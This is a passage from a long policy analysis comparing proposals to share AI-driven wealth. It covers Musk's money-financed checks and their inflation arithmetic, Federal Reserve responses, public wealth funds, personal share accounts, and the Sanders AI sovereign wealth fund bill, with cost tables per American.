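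Actual growth is about a tenth of that. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). This was the fastest growth in three years (Rugaber, *Inflation remains uncomfortably high despite a retreat in gas prices*, 2026). If growth continued at that rate for a year alongside the checks, prices would rise by about 35%. A $3,000 check would then buy what about $2,230 buys now, and someone with $10,000 in the bank would lose about $2,600 in purchasing power.

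The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. The last column gives the largest check that new money could pay for without raising prices, if nothing else added to the money supply.

| Output growth in the year | Price change with $3,000 checks | Largest monthly check with flat prices |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | +35% | about $320 |
| 20% | +17% | about $1,480 |
| 40.5% | none | $3,000 |
| 100% | −30% | about $7,400 |

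Even $320 is too high, because banks also create money when they lend. M2 grew by 5.9% in the year to October without any checks. Between June and September it grew at an annual rate of about 6%, faster than output, even though that was a strong quarter for output. Musk's forecast depends on output growing much faster than money, but so far output has grown more slowly.

His claim looks better over a longer period, because the same $9.5 trillion becomes a smaller percentage of the money supply each year as the supply grows. After ten years of checks, M2 would be about five times its present size, so output would also have to be about five times as large to keep prices at their present level. Musk has projected that Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, could increase output by a factor of 10 to 100, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*. If output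 grew tenfold over the decade, or about 26% a year, prices would rise by about 12% in the first year and 2% in the second, start to fall in the third, and end the decade at roughly half their present level.

### When people hold on to the money

The 35% figure is not a forecast, because velocity can change. If recipients saved most of their checks, velocity would fall and prices would rise by less. If they expected high inflation and hurried to spend the money, velocity would increase and prices would rise by more.

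After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve created huge sums of money. Some commentators predicted severe inflation, which did not arrive. INET, an economics research institute, attributes this to weak demand after the recession. But much of the new money was in reserves that banks hold at the Fed, which households could not spend. Federal checks would go straight into people's bank accounts.

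The pandemic is therefore a closer precedent. M2 grew by 26% in the year to February 2021, and inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022, according to the think-tank newsletter *Musk has identified the right problem, but can he help fix it?*. In Fortune (2024), the economists John Greenwood and Steve Hanke compared money growth and inflation in more than two dozen economies and found that money growth changed before inflation did. This is evidence against large checks paid for with new money, but it is not a clean test, because the pandemic also disrupted factories and shipping almost everywhere at about the same time, which would have raised prices anyway.

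Prices might rise very little in the first few months of the checks, while people saved the money, so supporters could declare the policy a success before most of the inflation had occurred.

### The same checks paid from taxes

Suppose Congress raises $9.5 trillion in taxes to pay for the checks. When the Treasury collects $3,000 from one person and sends it to another, one bank balance falls and the other rises by the same amount. The money supply does not have to grow, so prices can stay flat even if output does not increase.

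Some inflation is still possible. If a rich taxpayer would have spent $60 of every $100 and the recipient spends $90, moving $100 between them adds $30 to total spending. This raises velocity and may raise prices. The checks could also reduce output if people worked less, as recipients in the OpenResearch study did. A 2% fall in output would raise prices by about 2% if money and velocity did not change. Both effects are much smaller than the effect of a 40% increase in the money supply.

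Widerquist, the philosopher of basic income, would use taxes to control inflation, because he does not want a basic income to depend on Musk's forecast "year-after-year-after-year". He argues that the people who gain from the payments will at some point spend more, and the government will then have to discourage spending by wealthier people, which he considers best done with a well-targeted tax. His approach does not require extraordinary economic growth in the first year, but whether Congress could raise anything like $9.5 trillion is a separate and much harder problem.

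If the government borrows to fund the checks, the effect on the money supply depends on who buys the bonds. If savers buy them, their money goes to the people who receive checks, and the money supply need not grow. If the Fed or commercial banks buy them, the money supply generally does grow.

The other proposals carry less risk of inflation than checks paid for with new money. OpenAI's public wealth fund would pay out returns on assets, so the money would already exist. A person who sold one of Altman's shares would likewise get the buyer's money. Anthropic would accept borrowing after a sudden rise in unemployment, when many households have cut their spending. The claims processor who lost a $70,000 salary and receives $600 a week still spends less than before, so her benefits are unlikely to push prices up much.

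The best argument for Musk's checks is that they could replace spending lost to automation without causing inflation. When the invented firm replaced its ten employees, their pay went to its owners and its AI supplier, who may spend less of it than the employees did. If this happened across the country, businesses could struggle to sell what they produced. But there was no such shortage of spending in the third quarter of 2026, when consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2%. Rugaber reported that upper-income households accounted for much of that spending and that there were signs of poorer Americans relying more on credit.

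### If the checks come before the abundance

AI can raise prices before it lowers them. Companies have to build data centers and buy chips and electricity before AI can produce much, and they compete with everyone else for the same supplies. *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) gives the example of memory chips. AI companies want a specialized kind that uses up much of the industry's capacity, which leaves less for personal devices. The price of computers and related equipment rose 9.7% in a year.

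Consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October 2026, or 3.3% without food and energy (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). AI is only one of the causes. *Inflation runs hotter than expected* (Rugaber, 2026) also lists gas prices, tariffs and global turmoil. But many Fed officials blame data centers for some of the rise in inflation (AP, 2026), and large checks would have added to demand that was already strong.

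Philadelphia Fed president Anna Paulson said in March that the big productivity effects of AI, "if they come, seem likely to mostly lie ahead", according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed’s Paulson Says Productivity Gains From AI Still to Be Seen* (2026). The president of the St. Louis Fed, an optimist about AI, makes a similar point in the bank's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*. The evidence for lasting faster productivity growth is inconclusive, but the extra demand already exists.

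Musk could answer by starting with small checks and raising them as output grows. The IEA's *Elon Musk, the accidental monetarist?*, a sympathetic article from a free-market think tank in London, recommends a central bank bound by a rule that keeps money growth in line with output. Such a rule would fit his argument, but it would mean very small checks, or none, until the abundance arrived, so it would not help people who lost their jobs before then.

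### Goods that AI cannot multiply

Land is the main example of a good whose supply cannot grow, and Pratyush Rai raised it in his objection to Musk. The Henry George School of Social Science's *WHAT WOULD HENRY GEORGE SAY?* accepts Musk's reasoning for goods whose supply can grow but rejects it for land. Henry George was a 19th-century economist who wanted to tax land because nobody can produce more of it.

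The average price level can hide this problem. Suppose households spend two-thirds of their money on things robots can make and one-third on things in fixed supply. If prices halve for the first group and double for the second, the average does not change, and Musk could truthfully say there was no inflation.

The claims processor's cost of living might still rise. Suppose she spends $1,500 a month on rent in a sought-after area and $1,500 on everything else. If her rent doubles to $3,000 and her other costs halve to $750, she needs $3,750 a month to live as she did before on $3,000. A neighbor who owns her home outright gains from both the cheaper goods and the rising value of her land.

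Musk has a partial reply, because where people want to live can change. If people no longer have to live near work, some may leave expensive cities, and cheap construction and transport could make other towns more attractive. That would ease the pressure on rents but not remove it, since people also want to live near family, good schools and the sea. A land tax like the one Altman proposed in 2021 would return some of the landowners' gains to the public.

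Work that people want humans to do could also stay expensive. In July, Musk predicted that money would not matter by 2036, and one critic replied that police officers, doctors and nurses would not work "for free" (Fortune, 2026). If large checks made people less willing to take such jobs, employers would have to offer higher pay.

### What the Federal Reserve could do

The Fed aims for 2% inflation and raises interest rates when it expects prices to rise too quickly. Higher rates discourage people from borrowing to buy homes and cars, and companies from borrowing to invest. Banks then lend less, which slows the growth of the money supply. In September 2026 the Fed raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point to 3.75–4%, and in October it left the rate unchanged.

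If Congress sent out large checks, the Fed could try to offset the extra spending by raising interest rates. The checks might then cause little inflation but make mortgages and business loans much more expensive. A company that wanted to build a robot factory might have to wait, which would delay the abundance that Musk expects to pay for the checks.

The Fed could not do this while also creating the $9.5 trillion in the worked example. If it bought government bonds to fund the checks and then sold them to savers, the government would in effect be borrowing the money as usual. Congress could instead order the Fed to create the money and leave it in circulation, but then nobody would be well placed to stop the inflation. How much prices rose would depend on both who controlled the money and how much the robots produced.

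The economics blog Money and Banking explains that central banks also try to distinguish extra demand from extra supply. They resist extra demand because it raises prices, and accommodate extra supply because it lets the economy produce more without overheating. AI is currently causing some of both, so officials can agree on the technology's promise but disagree about interest rates.

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, is closer to Musk's view than most of his colleagues are. Levin quotes a column in which Warsh predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force". In October, though, Warsh warned of an AI "shock" and pledged to contain inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). His long-term forecast gives Musk some support, but it does not mean the Fed would tolerate a burst of inflation in the meantime.

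### Musk's prediction of deflation

Musk told a podcast that the deflation he predicted in June could arrive within three years and that interest rates would eventually drift toward zero, according to the Miami Herald. In April he warned that the government "must issue dollars to people or there will be massive disinflation". He probably meant falling prices there too, because disinflation means that prices rise more slowly, as when inflation falls from 4% to 2%, and it is usually welcome.

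Musk argued in December 2025 that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as AI and robotics increase output (Fortune (2025)). That is hard to reconcile with his remark about creating money in a database. A central bank can create money very quickly if the law allows it, so lasting deflation would require a policy failure as well as a large increase in output.

Still, the prediction has some precedent. US prices fell for much of the late 19th century while output grew quickly, partly because the gold standard limited the money supply. If AI had a similar effect today, the Fed would cut interest rates first. Once rates were close to zero, further cuts would do little, and checks paid for with new money could be one of the better ways to increase spending. The checks would have to be large enough to stop prices from falling, but that might take much less than a high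 income.

Sanyal, the former adviser to India's finance ministry, rejects the prediction. He wrote that AI and robots will not produce so much "in excess of money or demand that there will be no inflation" (Fox Business). According to Pavithran's *‘Best way’ to handle mass AI layoffs?*, Sanyal thinks Musk is making the classic mistake of treating demand as fixed. He argues that people have always found new things to want as they grew richer, and that if demand were limited, modern economies would already have no inflation and no jobs.

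This is a good reply to the idea that people will run out of things to buy, but it does not refute the money-and-output argument. Prices can fall even when people want more, if they have too little money to buy everything at the old prices. Sanyal's warning about bankruptcy also fits checks funded by borrowing better than checks funded by new money. The US government can create dollars to pay its dollar debts, and the danger in doing so is inflation.

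### The data that would decide the matter

The most useful test compares the growth of output with the growth of M2 over several years. One strong quarter is not enough, especially when data center construction is part of the growth. If output grew by 15% a year while M2 grew by 6% and prices fell, Musk would have strong evidence that the economy could absorb some new money. In late 2026, output is growing by roughly 4% and M2 by roughly 6%, and prices are rising, which is evidence against starting the checks now.

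Prices of particular goods would help show whether AI was causing prices to fall. On Musk's account, prices should fall first where AI and robots do most of the work, such as in software and some manufacturing. If those prices fell while rents in desirable areas kept rising, that would support Musk's view of production and his critics' view of land. A recession could also lower prices across the economy, so falling prices would point to AI only if output was also rising.

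Economists would also need to know how much of each check people spend and how quickly. A trial that paid everyone in one town could measure this and show whether landlords raised rents. It would be less useful for estimating the effect on grocery or car prices, because most of those goods would come from places where nobody had received a check.

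## Cash payments or a share of ownership

Tax-funded checks and dividends from a fund both carry little risk of inflation, so inflation is little reason to prefer one to the other. They differ more in who ends up owning the companies that profit from AI.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, written for the research group Epoch AI, economic researchers Trammell and Ho (2026) compare how far the main proposals give citizens control over capital (the companies and machines that produce income) as well as some of the income. They leave aside how much tax the government collects. Their definition of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, includes capable robots.

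Under a basic income, citizens control companies only indirectly, by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also makes the state a shareholder, so the state can vote on company decisions and will keep receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives citizens shares in their own names, so they can vote and collect dividends directly.

Trammell and Ho add two extreme cases. In one, the owners of robots choose to give money away every year, which leaves everyone else with no control. In the other, each citizen has a "kill switch" that can turn off some valuable machine, much as workers can withdraw their labor in a strike. They admit that the kill switch might sound cartoonish, and use it mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

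Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the ranking is not strict. A state fund that votes a large block of shares may influence a company more than millions of small shareholders who never vote. People who own an index fund usually have no vote in the companies it holds, because the fund's manager casts the votes. The same would apply to people with the federal children's accounts that Anthropic wants to extend to adults.

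### When AI shares double and then halve

Suppose there is $20,000 in AI company shares for every American. Under a check plan, the shares would stay with their current owners and Congress would give everyone $1,000 a year from taxes. A state fund would hold the shares and pay out 5% of their value each year. With personal accounts, everyone would hold $20,000 in shares directly. Suppose share prices then double in one year and halve in the next. For simplicity, this example ignores the effect of payouts on the balance.

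| | Federal check | State fund | Personal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the shares | Present shareholders | The state | Each person |
| Who votes them | Present shareholders | Officials or a board | Each person, or a fund manager |
| Can the recipient sell them? | No | No | Yes, unless the law forbids it |
| Who bears a fall in price | Present shareholders, and taxpayers if revenue falls | Everyone, through smaller payouts | The account holder |
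| At the start | $1,000 a year | $1,000 a year | $20,000 in shares |
| After prices double | $1,000 a year | $2,000 a year | $40,000 in shares |
| After prices halve | $1,000 a year | $1,000 a year | $20,000 in shares |

Even though the shares return to their original value, the rise and fall can leave people better or worse off. A family that took on a higher rent when the fund paid $2,000 per person would have to manage on $1,000 per person a year later. With personal accounts, a lot depends on when people need the money. If the claims processor lost her job at the peak, she could sell her shares for $40,000, while a colleague who lost the same job a year later would get $20,000. An 18-year-old who received $20,000 in shares at the peak would have $10,000 a year later.

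A ban on selling would stop people from giving up their stake at a bad price. It would also stop the claims processor from using hers to pay the rent, unless the shares paid dividends.

The check looks safest for households because it moves some of their risk to the federal budget. A crash would reduce revenue from the tax on capital gains, and the government would have to borrow, raise other taxes or cut the payment. It can usually borrow through a bad year far more easily than a household can.

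### What owners gain

If AI share prices rose tenfold over a decade and stayed there, the state fund would pay $10,000 a year. The check would stay at $1,000 unless Congress voted to raise it. Ownership is also a kind of insurance against losing work to AI, since the shares should gain value when AI companies profit by replacing workers.

Shares also have an advantage over taxes if an AI developer moves its headquarters and profits to another country. The US government might lose much of its tax revenue from the company, but American shareholders would receive the same dividends as before.

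Trammell and Ho also mention a political argument, that if a few people own most of the machines, they may gain enough influence to threaten everyone else. Wide ownership could therefore protect even people who own nothing. A large state fund might also buy into private companies that are closed to small investors and manage the investment more cheaply.

### Cash now and shares later

The Treasury could send checks as soon as Congress provided the money. A fund would first have to acquire assets, and AI shares may produce little cash for years. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026 in internal documents, and that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion.

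Taxes also draw on the whole economy. If a price war cuts AI developers' profits and their customers keep the gains, a fund of AI shares will lose value, but the government can still tax the customers' profits.

Trammell and Ho point out that people who want ownership can buy shares with their checks. They could choose ordinary shares, cheaper shares without votes, or something more tangible, such as a family farm. The usual objection is that many people would save too little or invest badly. Participants in the OpenResearch study did save little of their $1,000 a month, but they had low incomes and many immediate uses for the money. If it had gone into a locked account, they might have built up assets but fallen behind on their bills.

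### Could a government stop paying?

People who depend on a check depend on politicians to keep sending it. Trammell and Ho argue that industrialization made workers valuable to the rich and powerful and brought them together in cities where they could strike, which may be part of why democracy and the welfare state grew. If machines do the work, a strike threatens nobody, and a government might eventually neglect people whose labor it no longer needs.

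Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already pay large sums to retired and disabled people, whose labor few employers want. But those people have working relatives and live among voters who expect to need the same help one day, so the comparison does not show how a government would treat people if hardly anyone worked.

Alaska is the best American test of whether a fund makes payments safer. In *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a June speech to the Senate, Sanders (2026) held up the state's oil fund as a model, but the figures he gave show the yearly check falling from over $3,000 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, Patrick Schena (2026), who studies sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University, puts this year's check at $1,200 and the fund's value at $91 billion. That value is roughly $120,000 per resident,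 so the state is paying out about 1% of the fund as dividends.

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but not the dividend paid to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend money, and the state supreme court upheld the veto a year later. The legislature now uses the fund's earnings for the state budget too, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and roads. A resident cannot sell her part of the fund or sue for a larger check.

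Norway has protected its savings better. Its fund is worth over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen according to Prospect. A fiscal guideline limits normal withdrawals to the fund's expected real return, currently about 3%, which is nearly $12,000 per citizen each year. This is good evidence that a democracy can leave a huge fund alone for decades. But parliament spends the withdrawals through the national budget and pays no personal dividend, so Norway provides no evidence about whether politicians would protect individual payments.

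An article from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, gives a less encouraging American example. The original Social Security Act of 1935 was meant to build large reserves from payroll taxes, but Congress largely abandoned that model within four years. The article describes Canada's pension fund as a better model because its assets are legally separate from the government's and its governing law can change only with broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government.

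Still, Social Security's monthly payments have lasted much longer than the plan for its reserves. The Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right in their benefits, but Congress has kept paying them because tens of millions of voters depend on them. Alaska's dividend comes from a fund, but politicians cut it, so a fund seems to protect the capital more than the payment.

Personal accounts have stronger protection in the United States, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. But they are not completely safe. Congress could tax them heavily, and in 2008 Argentina moved the savings in individual private pension accounts into the state system.

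### The Sanders bill

On June 18 Bernie Sanders introduced a Senate bill for a much larger public stake than any AI company has offered. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would make large AI companies issue new shares to the government until the government owned half of each company. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 10% would be left with 5%. Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but whenever a company later issued shares, for example to employees, it would owe the fund an equal number.

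The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots or large AI models. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI operations. That would be extremely hard for a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine and other products.

A seven-member commission would manage the fund, vote its shares and choose representatives for company boards. The president would nominate its members for five-year terms from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan, but one party would write all of them whenever it controlled both chambers, as Republicans do now.

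With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass one.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that 5% of the fund would provide more than $1,000 a year for everyone in America. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a check. Congress would have to release the money, as Alaska's legislature does with that state's fund, and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead.

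It is also unclear where $350 billion in cash would come from. Under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell shares. If the commission chose not to sell any, it would have to rely on dividends. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay their shareholders a total of $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. Some of them are losing money, and others need their cash for data centers.

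Sanders's office adds that AI companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would not lose any invested money. But the fund would lose as much as the other shareholders combined. If the companies lost half their value, the payment would fall to a little over $500.

The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee on June 18. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) showed no further action as of August and only one sponsor. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, and it will expire when this Congress ends in early January. The idea has more support among the public. Schena cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half of their stock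 to a public fund.

### Trump and Vance on public stakes

Trump likes public ownership too, but he wants companies to offer the shares voluntarily. He told reporters in June that a stake would "make 'em rich", according to Axios. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as saying of Sanders that on economics "we have certain things that aren't that far apart".

Vice President JD Vance gave a fuller argument in a podcast interview that month. He said that even if AI companies create trillions of dollars in value, taxes alone would struggle to spread it widely enough, Digital Today reported. According to Tom's Hardware, he also said the president prefers equity to cash payouts, a position closer to Altman's than to Musk's.

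Schena counts 30 government investments in companies under Trump since January 2025, worth $27 billion in total. The income from these investments goes to the government without being set aside for a particular use, and Schena knows of no rule that would direct income from AI shares to displaced workers. In 2025, Trump ordered officials to draft plans for a national wealth fund, but his administration has made little progress on it. Without a rule for payouts, a public stake would bring money to the Treasury but might not help displaced workers.

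Some of Trump's allies dislike the idea. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Republican senators are divided (Chalfant 2026, *Debatable*). Josh Hawley says he is not a fan of "big government owning Big Tech" but is warmer toward a sovereign wealth fund. Mike Rounds worries that the government could tie itself to one company and then find that a competitor has a better product.

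### A regulator that owns shares

Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share Senator Bernie Sanders's goals but doubt his method. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that a government with a large stake would gain from weak rules, less competition and the rapid adoption of AI, responsible or not. If the chipmaker Nvidia doubled in value, the fund's Nvidia stake would double too, so its managers would want Nvidia to sell chips as much as any private investor would.

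A rule that made AI safer but reduced the value of AI companies by 10% would cost a $7 trillion fund $700 billion. If the fund paid out 5%, a family of four would lose about $400 a year. Politicians who supported the rule would have to explain that loss to voters, who would not see the accidents it prevented.

Senator Angus King makes the same objection, telling Chalfant that public stakes create "a built-in conflict of interest". Axios noted that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of the company's models. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the talks about such a stake became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

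Schneier and his co-author use Norway as their main example. They say the stakes its fund holds in oil companies have not made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on oil has held back its climate policy. Prospect also notes that Norway still issues licenses for Arctic oil and gas. But Norway would have strong reasons to protect its oil industry even if the fund owned no oil shares, because the industry provides jobs, taxes and profits from state-owned production. Norway is therefore better evidence about the effects of depending on an industry than about the effects of owning shares in it.

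The Sanders bill partly addresses this problem. Its commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but they would not have to seek the highest possible return. Their representatives on company boards could put these goals ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties to other shareholders. The commission would also publish its votes every quarter. These rules might make the commission a responsible shareholder, but Congress would still write the country's AI laws, and its members would still hear from voters who wanted larger payments.

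The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, objects that the bill would put government representatives with the same goals on the boards of competing companies, where they would probably vote alike. American antitrust law normally forbids one person from serving as a director of two competitors for this reason. The bill prohibits the commission from coordinating competitors, but a court would probably struggle to distinguish coordination from several directors following the same instructions.

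Another possible reply is that taxes create a similar conflict. The government already collects 21% of corporate profit, so it loses revenue when a rule makes AI less profitable. Schneier and his co-author would prefer to tax data centers' energy use or AI tokens, and either tax would raise less if regulation slowed the industry. I still think the conflict is worse with shares, because their price reflects profits that investors expect many years from now and can fall the day Congress announces a rule. Tax revenue usually falls later and more gradually.

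A more diversified fund would reduce the government's conflict of interest while keeping public ownership. If AI developers made up a tenth of the fund's assets, a 10% fall in their value would lower the fund's value by only 1%. Giving up voting rights would not help much, since the government would still profit from a higher share price.

Schneier and his co-author would influence AI companies differently, through publicly developed models that private ones have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, a Swiss model built by public institutions. They concede that it cannot seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance. A public model also would not give displaced workers an income, so the plan would still need a tax to pay for one.

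Bernie Sanders wants to control AI through regulation as well as share ownership. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a separate bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A pause would probably reduce the value of the shares in his proposed fund. Sanders seems willing to accept that, but a later Congress that depended on the dividends might not be.

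### Where the four proposals stand

Musk is the clearest supporter of cash. The Sanders bill names him among industry leaders who support an AI sovereign wealth fund, but the April post it quotes as evidence is about federal checks and doesn't mention a fund. Three days after Sanders introduced the bill, Musk wrote that it would be better to send people money from the Treasury. His checks would avoid the conflict of interest that comes with public ownership, but recipients would have to trust future governments to keep paying, and Musk has not said what would protect them.

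In April, OpenAI proposed a state fund with a broad range of assets, so the conflict would be smaller than under the Sanders bill. The stake in OpenAI reportedly under discussion would increase it again. Reports differ on whether that fund would last. The Decoder described one modeled on Alaska's, while The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America’s Future?* described a trust that would sell its assets over ten years, leaving nothing for workers who lost their jobs after that.

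Altman's phrase "collective ownership" could mean a state fund or personal assets like the shares in his 2021 plan. Universal basic compute would also belong to each person, but unlike shares in an AI company such as OpenAI, it would carry no vote in the company and no claim on its profits.

Amodei and Anthropic combine personal capital accounts with cash relief. The Sanders bill also presents Anthropic as having proposed a sovereign wealth fund, but the company has only listed such funds as a possibility for severe job losses. Combining accounts with cash relief suits the claims processor better than either alone, since extended benefits could pay her rent during a market crash and she would not have to sell her shares at low prices. But if unemployment stayed near 5%, the extended benefits would not start, and she might have to sell anyway.

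## How much each proposal could pay, and who would pay for it

Each American would get only a few dollars a year from the stakes that OpenAI has discussed and Anthropic has announced, so whether the claims processor has to sell her shares matters less.

This section compares the proposals by yearly payment per person, which is each proposal's yearly total divided by 342 million, roughly the population of the United States, including children. For funds that hold shares, the yearly total is 4% of the fund's value, unless the proposer chose another rate. Four percent is high for AI companies, which mostly pay small dividends or none, so a fund would probably have to sell some shares to keep paying it.

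### From $5 to $1,000 a year

A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. A payout of 4% of that stake would be $1.7 billion, or about $5 per American. If OpenAI were worth twice as much, the payment would be about $10.

Altman wants Anthropic, Google and Meta to give similar stakes, according to Decrypt's *OpenAI Offers US Government a $42 Billion Slice of Itself* (2026). The Fulcrum adds Microsoft and Nvidia to the list and estimates that 5% of all six companies, including OpenAI, would be worth around $800 billion. A fund of that size would pay each American about $94 a year. If it instead sold all its shares in equal parts over ten years, each American would get about $234 a year for those ten years and nothing afterward, assuming share prices didn't change.

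Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market in November, according to the Associated Press. At that value, its 5% share fund would start with about $87.5 billion and could pay $10 per American. Amodei's 3% token tax would raise about $9 per American if AI companies had $100 billion in taxable revenue, and about $18 if they had $200 billion. The $100 billion assumption now looks low, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue alone was equivalent to $67 billion a year.

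The $7 trillion fund in the Sanders bill would provide about $1,020 per American if it paid out 5%, or $820 at the 4% rate used for the other funds. The payment also depends on which companies have to contribute. In July, Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* put the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion. A 50% stake in all four would provide only about $560 per American at 5%, so the senator's estimate also relies on chipmakers and other large companies.

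| Source of money | Assumptions | Total a year | Per American a year | Offered as a personal payment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $852 billion company, 4% payout | $1.7 billion | $5 | Not settled in the talks |
| 3% token tax | $100 billion in AI revenue | $3 billion | $9 | No; Amodei left redistribution to the government |
| 5% of Anthropic | $1.75 trillion company, 4% payout | $3.5 billion | $10 | No; recipients undecided |
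| 5% of six AI companies | $800 billion in shares, 4% payout | $32 billion | $94 | Not settled, and the other companies have not agreed |
| Sanders fund | $7 trillion in shares, 5% payout | $350 billion | $1,020 | An illustration; Congress would decide |
| $12,000 for each adult | 265 million adults | $3.2 trillion | $9,300 | A benchmark; no proposer has offered it |

The table leaves out Musk's proposal because he hasn't named an amount. Altman's 2021 plan came closest to a basic income, at a projected $13,500 per adult, because it would have taxed land as well as companies and given people the shares directly. A fund that keeps its shares and pays out 4% needs far more wealth to make the same payment.

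### $12,000 for every adult

Hoynes and Rothstein's *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (2019) concluded that a basic income large enough to help poor families would be "enormously expensive". It estimated that paying every adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3 trillion a year. That would equal about 75% of all federal spending and, without cuts elsewhere, would require "nearly doubling federal tax revenue", according to a passage quoted in Pacific Standard's *A Universal Basic Income Might Hurt Poor People More Than Help*.

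The estimate is in 2017 dollars. Paying $12,000 to each of today's 265 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, so it would have to raise about 60% more. But prices have risen by more than a third since 2017, and matching the original buying power would take about $16,500 per adult. That would cost $4.4 trillion and require about 84% more revenue, so the original conclusion is still roughly right.

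Ending existing programs would not save enough. If Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid stayed, abolishing all the other main income programs would cover only about a fifth of the cost. If those three ended too, the average older person would lose more than a third of their benefits, even after receiving the $12,000.

The headline cost overstates how much money would move from one person to another, because most taxpayers would also get the payment. Suppose the government raised the $3.2 trillion with a tax on all pay and benefits. These total about $16 trillion, half of a national output of roughly $32 trillion, so the rate would have to be 20%. The claims processor would pay $14,000 in tax on her old $70,000 salary and receive $12,000, a net loss of $2,000. She would gain $2,000 if she earned $50,000 and the full $12,000 if she had no job. Someone earning $300,000 would lose $48,000.

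That tax fits badly with a forecast that AI will shrink wages. Taxing companies instead would leave them with no profit. Corporate profits are a little under 12% of national income, or about $3.8 trillion, and the payments would take more than 80% of that on top of the existing 21% tax.

### Paying only people without work

Amodei's plan pays fewer people, so it can pay each of them more from the same revenue. If all 17 million people out of work at 10% unemployment received the claims processor's $600 a week for a full year, each would get $31,200, and the total cost would be about $530 billion, or $1,550 per American. Giving every adult $12,000 would cost six times as much.

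If unemployment reached about 25%, as it did in the Depression, paying everyone out of work the $20,000 floor from the earlier example would cost around $850 billion, or $2,500 per American. The government would have to find that money while losing income and payroll tax from tens of millions of people. At today's values, neither Anthropic's share fund nor a 3% token tax would noticeably reduce the bill, so nearly all of it would have to be covered by broader taxes or borrowing.

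### Working backwards from a high income

Suppose a high income means $60,000 a year for each adult, which is close to what a typical full-time worker earns now, and stays at that level as the economy grows. The payments would cost $15.9 trillion, about half of everything the country now produces. To raise that much, the government would need one of the following:

- **A fifth of national output.** The economy would have to be about 2.5 times its present size. That would take 22 years of growth at 4.3%, the rate in the third quarter of 2026, or six and a half years at 15%.
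- **Half of all AI profits.** Those profits would have to reach about $32 trillion a year, as much as the whole US economy produces today.
- **A 4% payout from a public fund.** The fund would need almost $400 trillion in assets.
- **A 3% tax on AI revenue.** Revenue would have to exceed $500 trillion.

Forecasts differ on how soon AI could fund these proposals. Moneywise reports a moderate Dallas Fed projection in which AI adds about $2,900 per American to yearly output by 2050. Even if the government could collect all of that, it would not be enough to fund a basic income.

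Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute model a much faster change. In the most extreme of their three scenarios, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32% higher, and growth reaches 15% a year. The labor share, on their measure, falls from 60% to 45%. In a $32 trillion economy, those changes would raise capital owners' yearly income by about $10 trillion. A tax that took half of the increase could pay each adult nearly $20,000, which is a serious basic income but only a third of the $60,000. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth.

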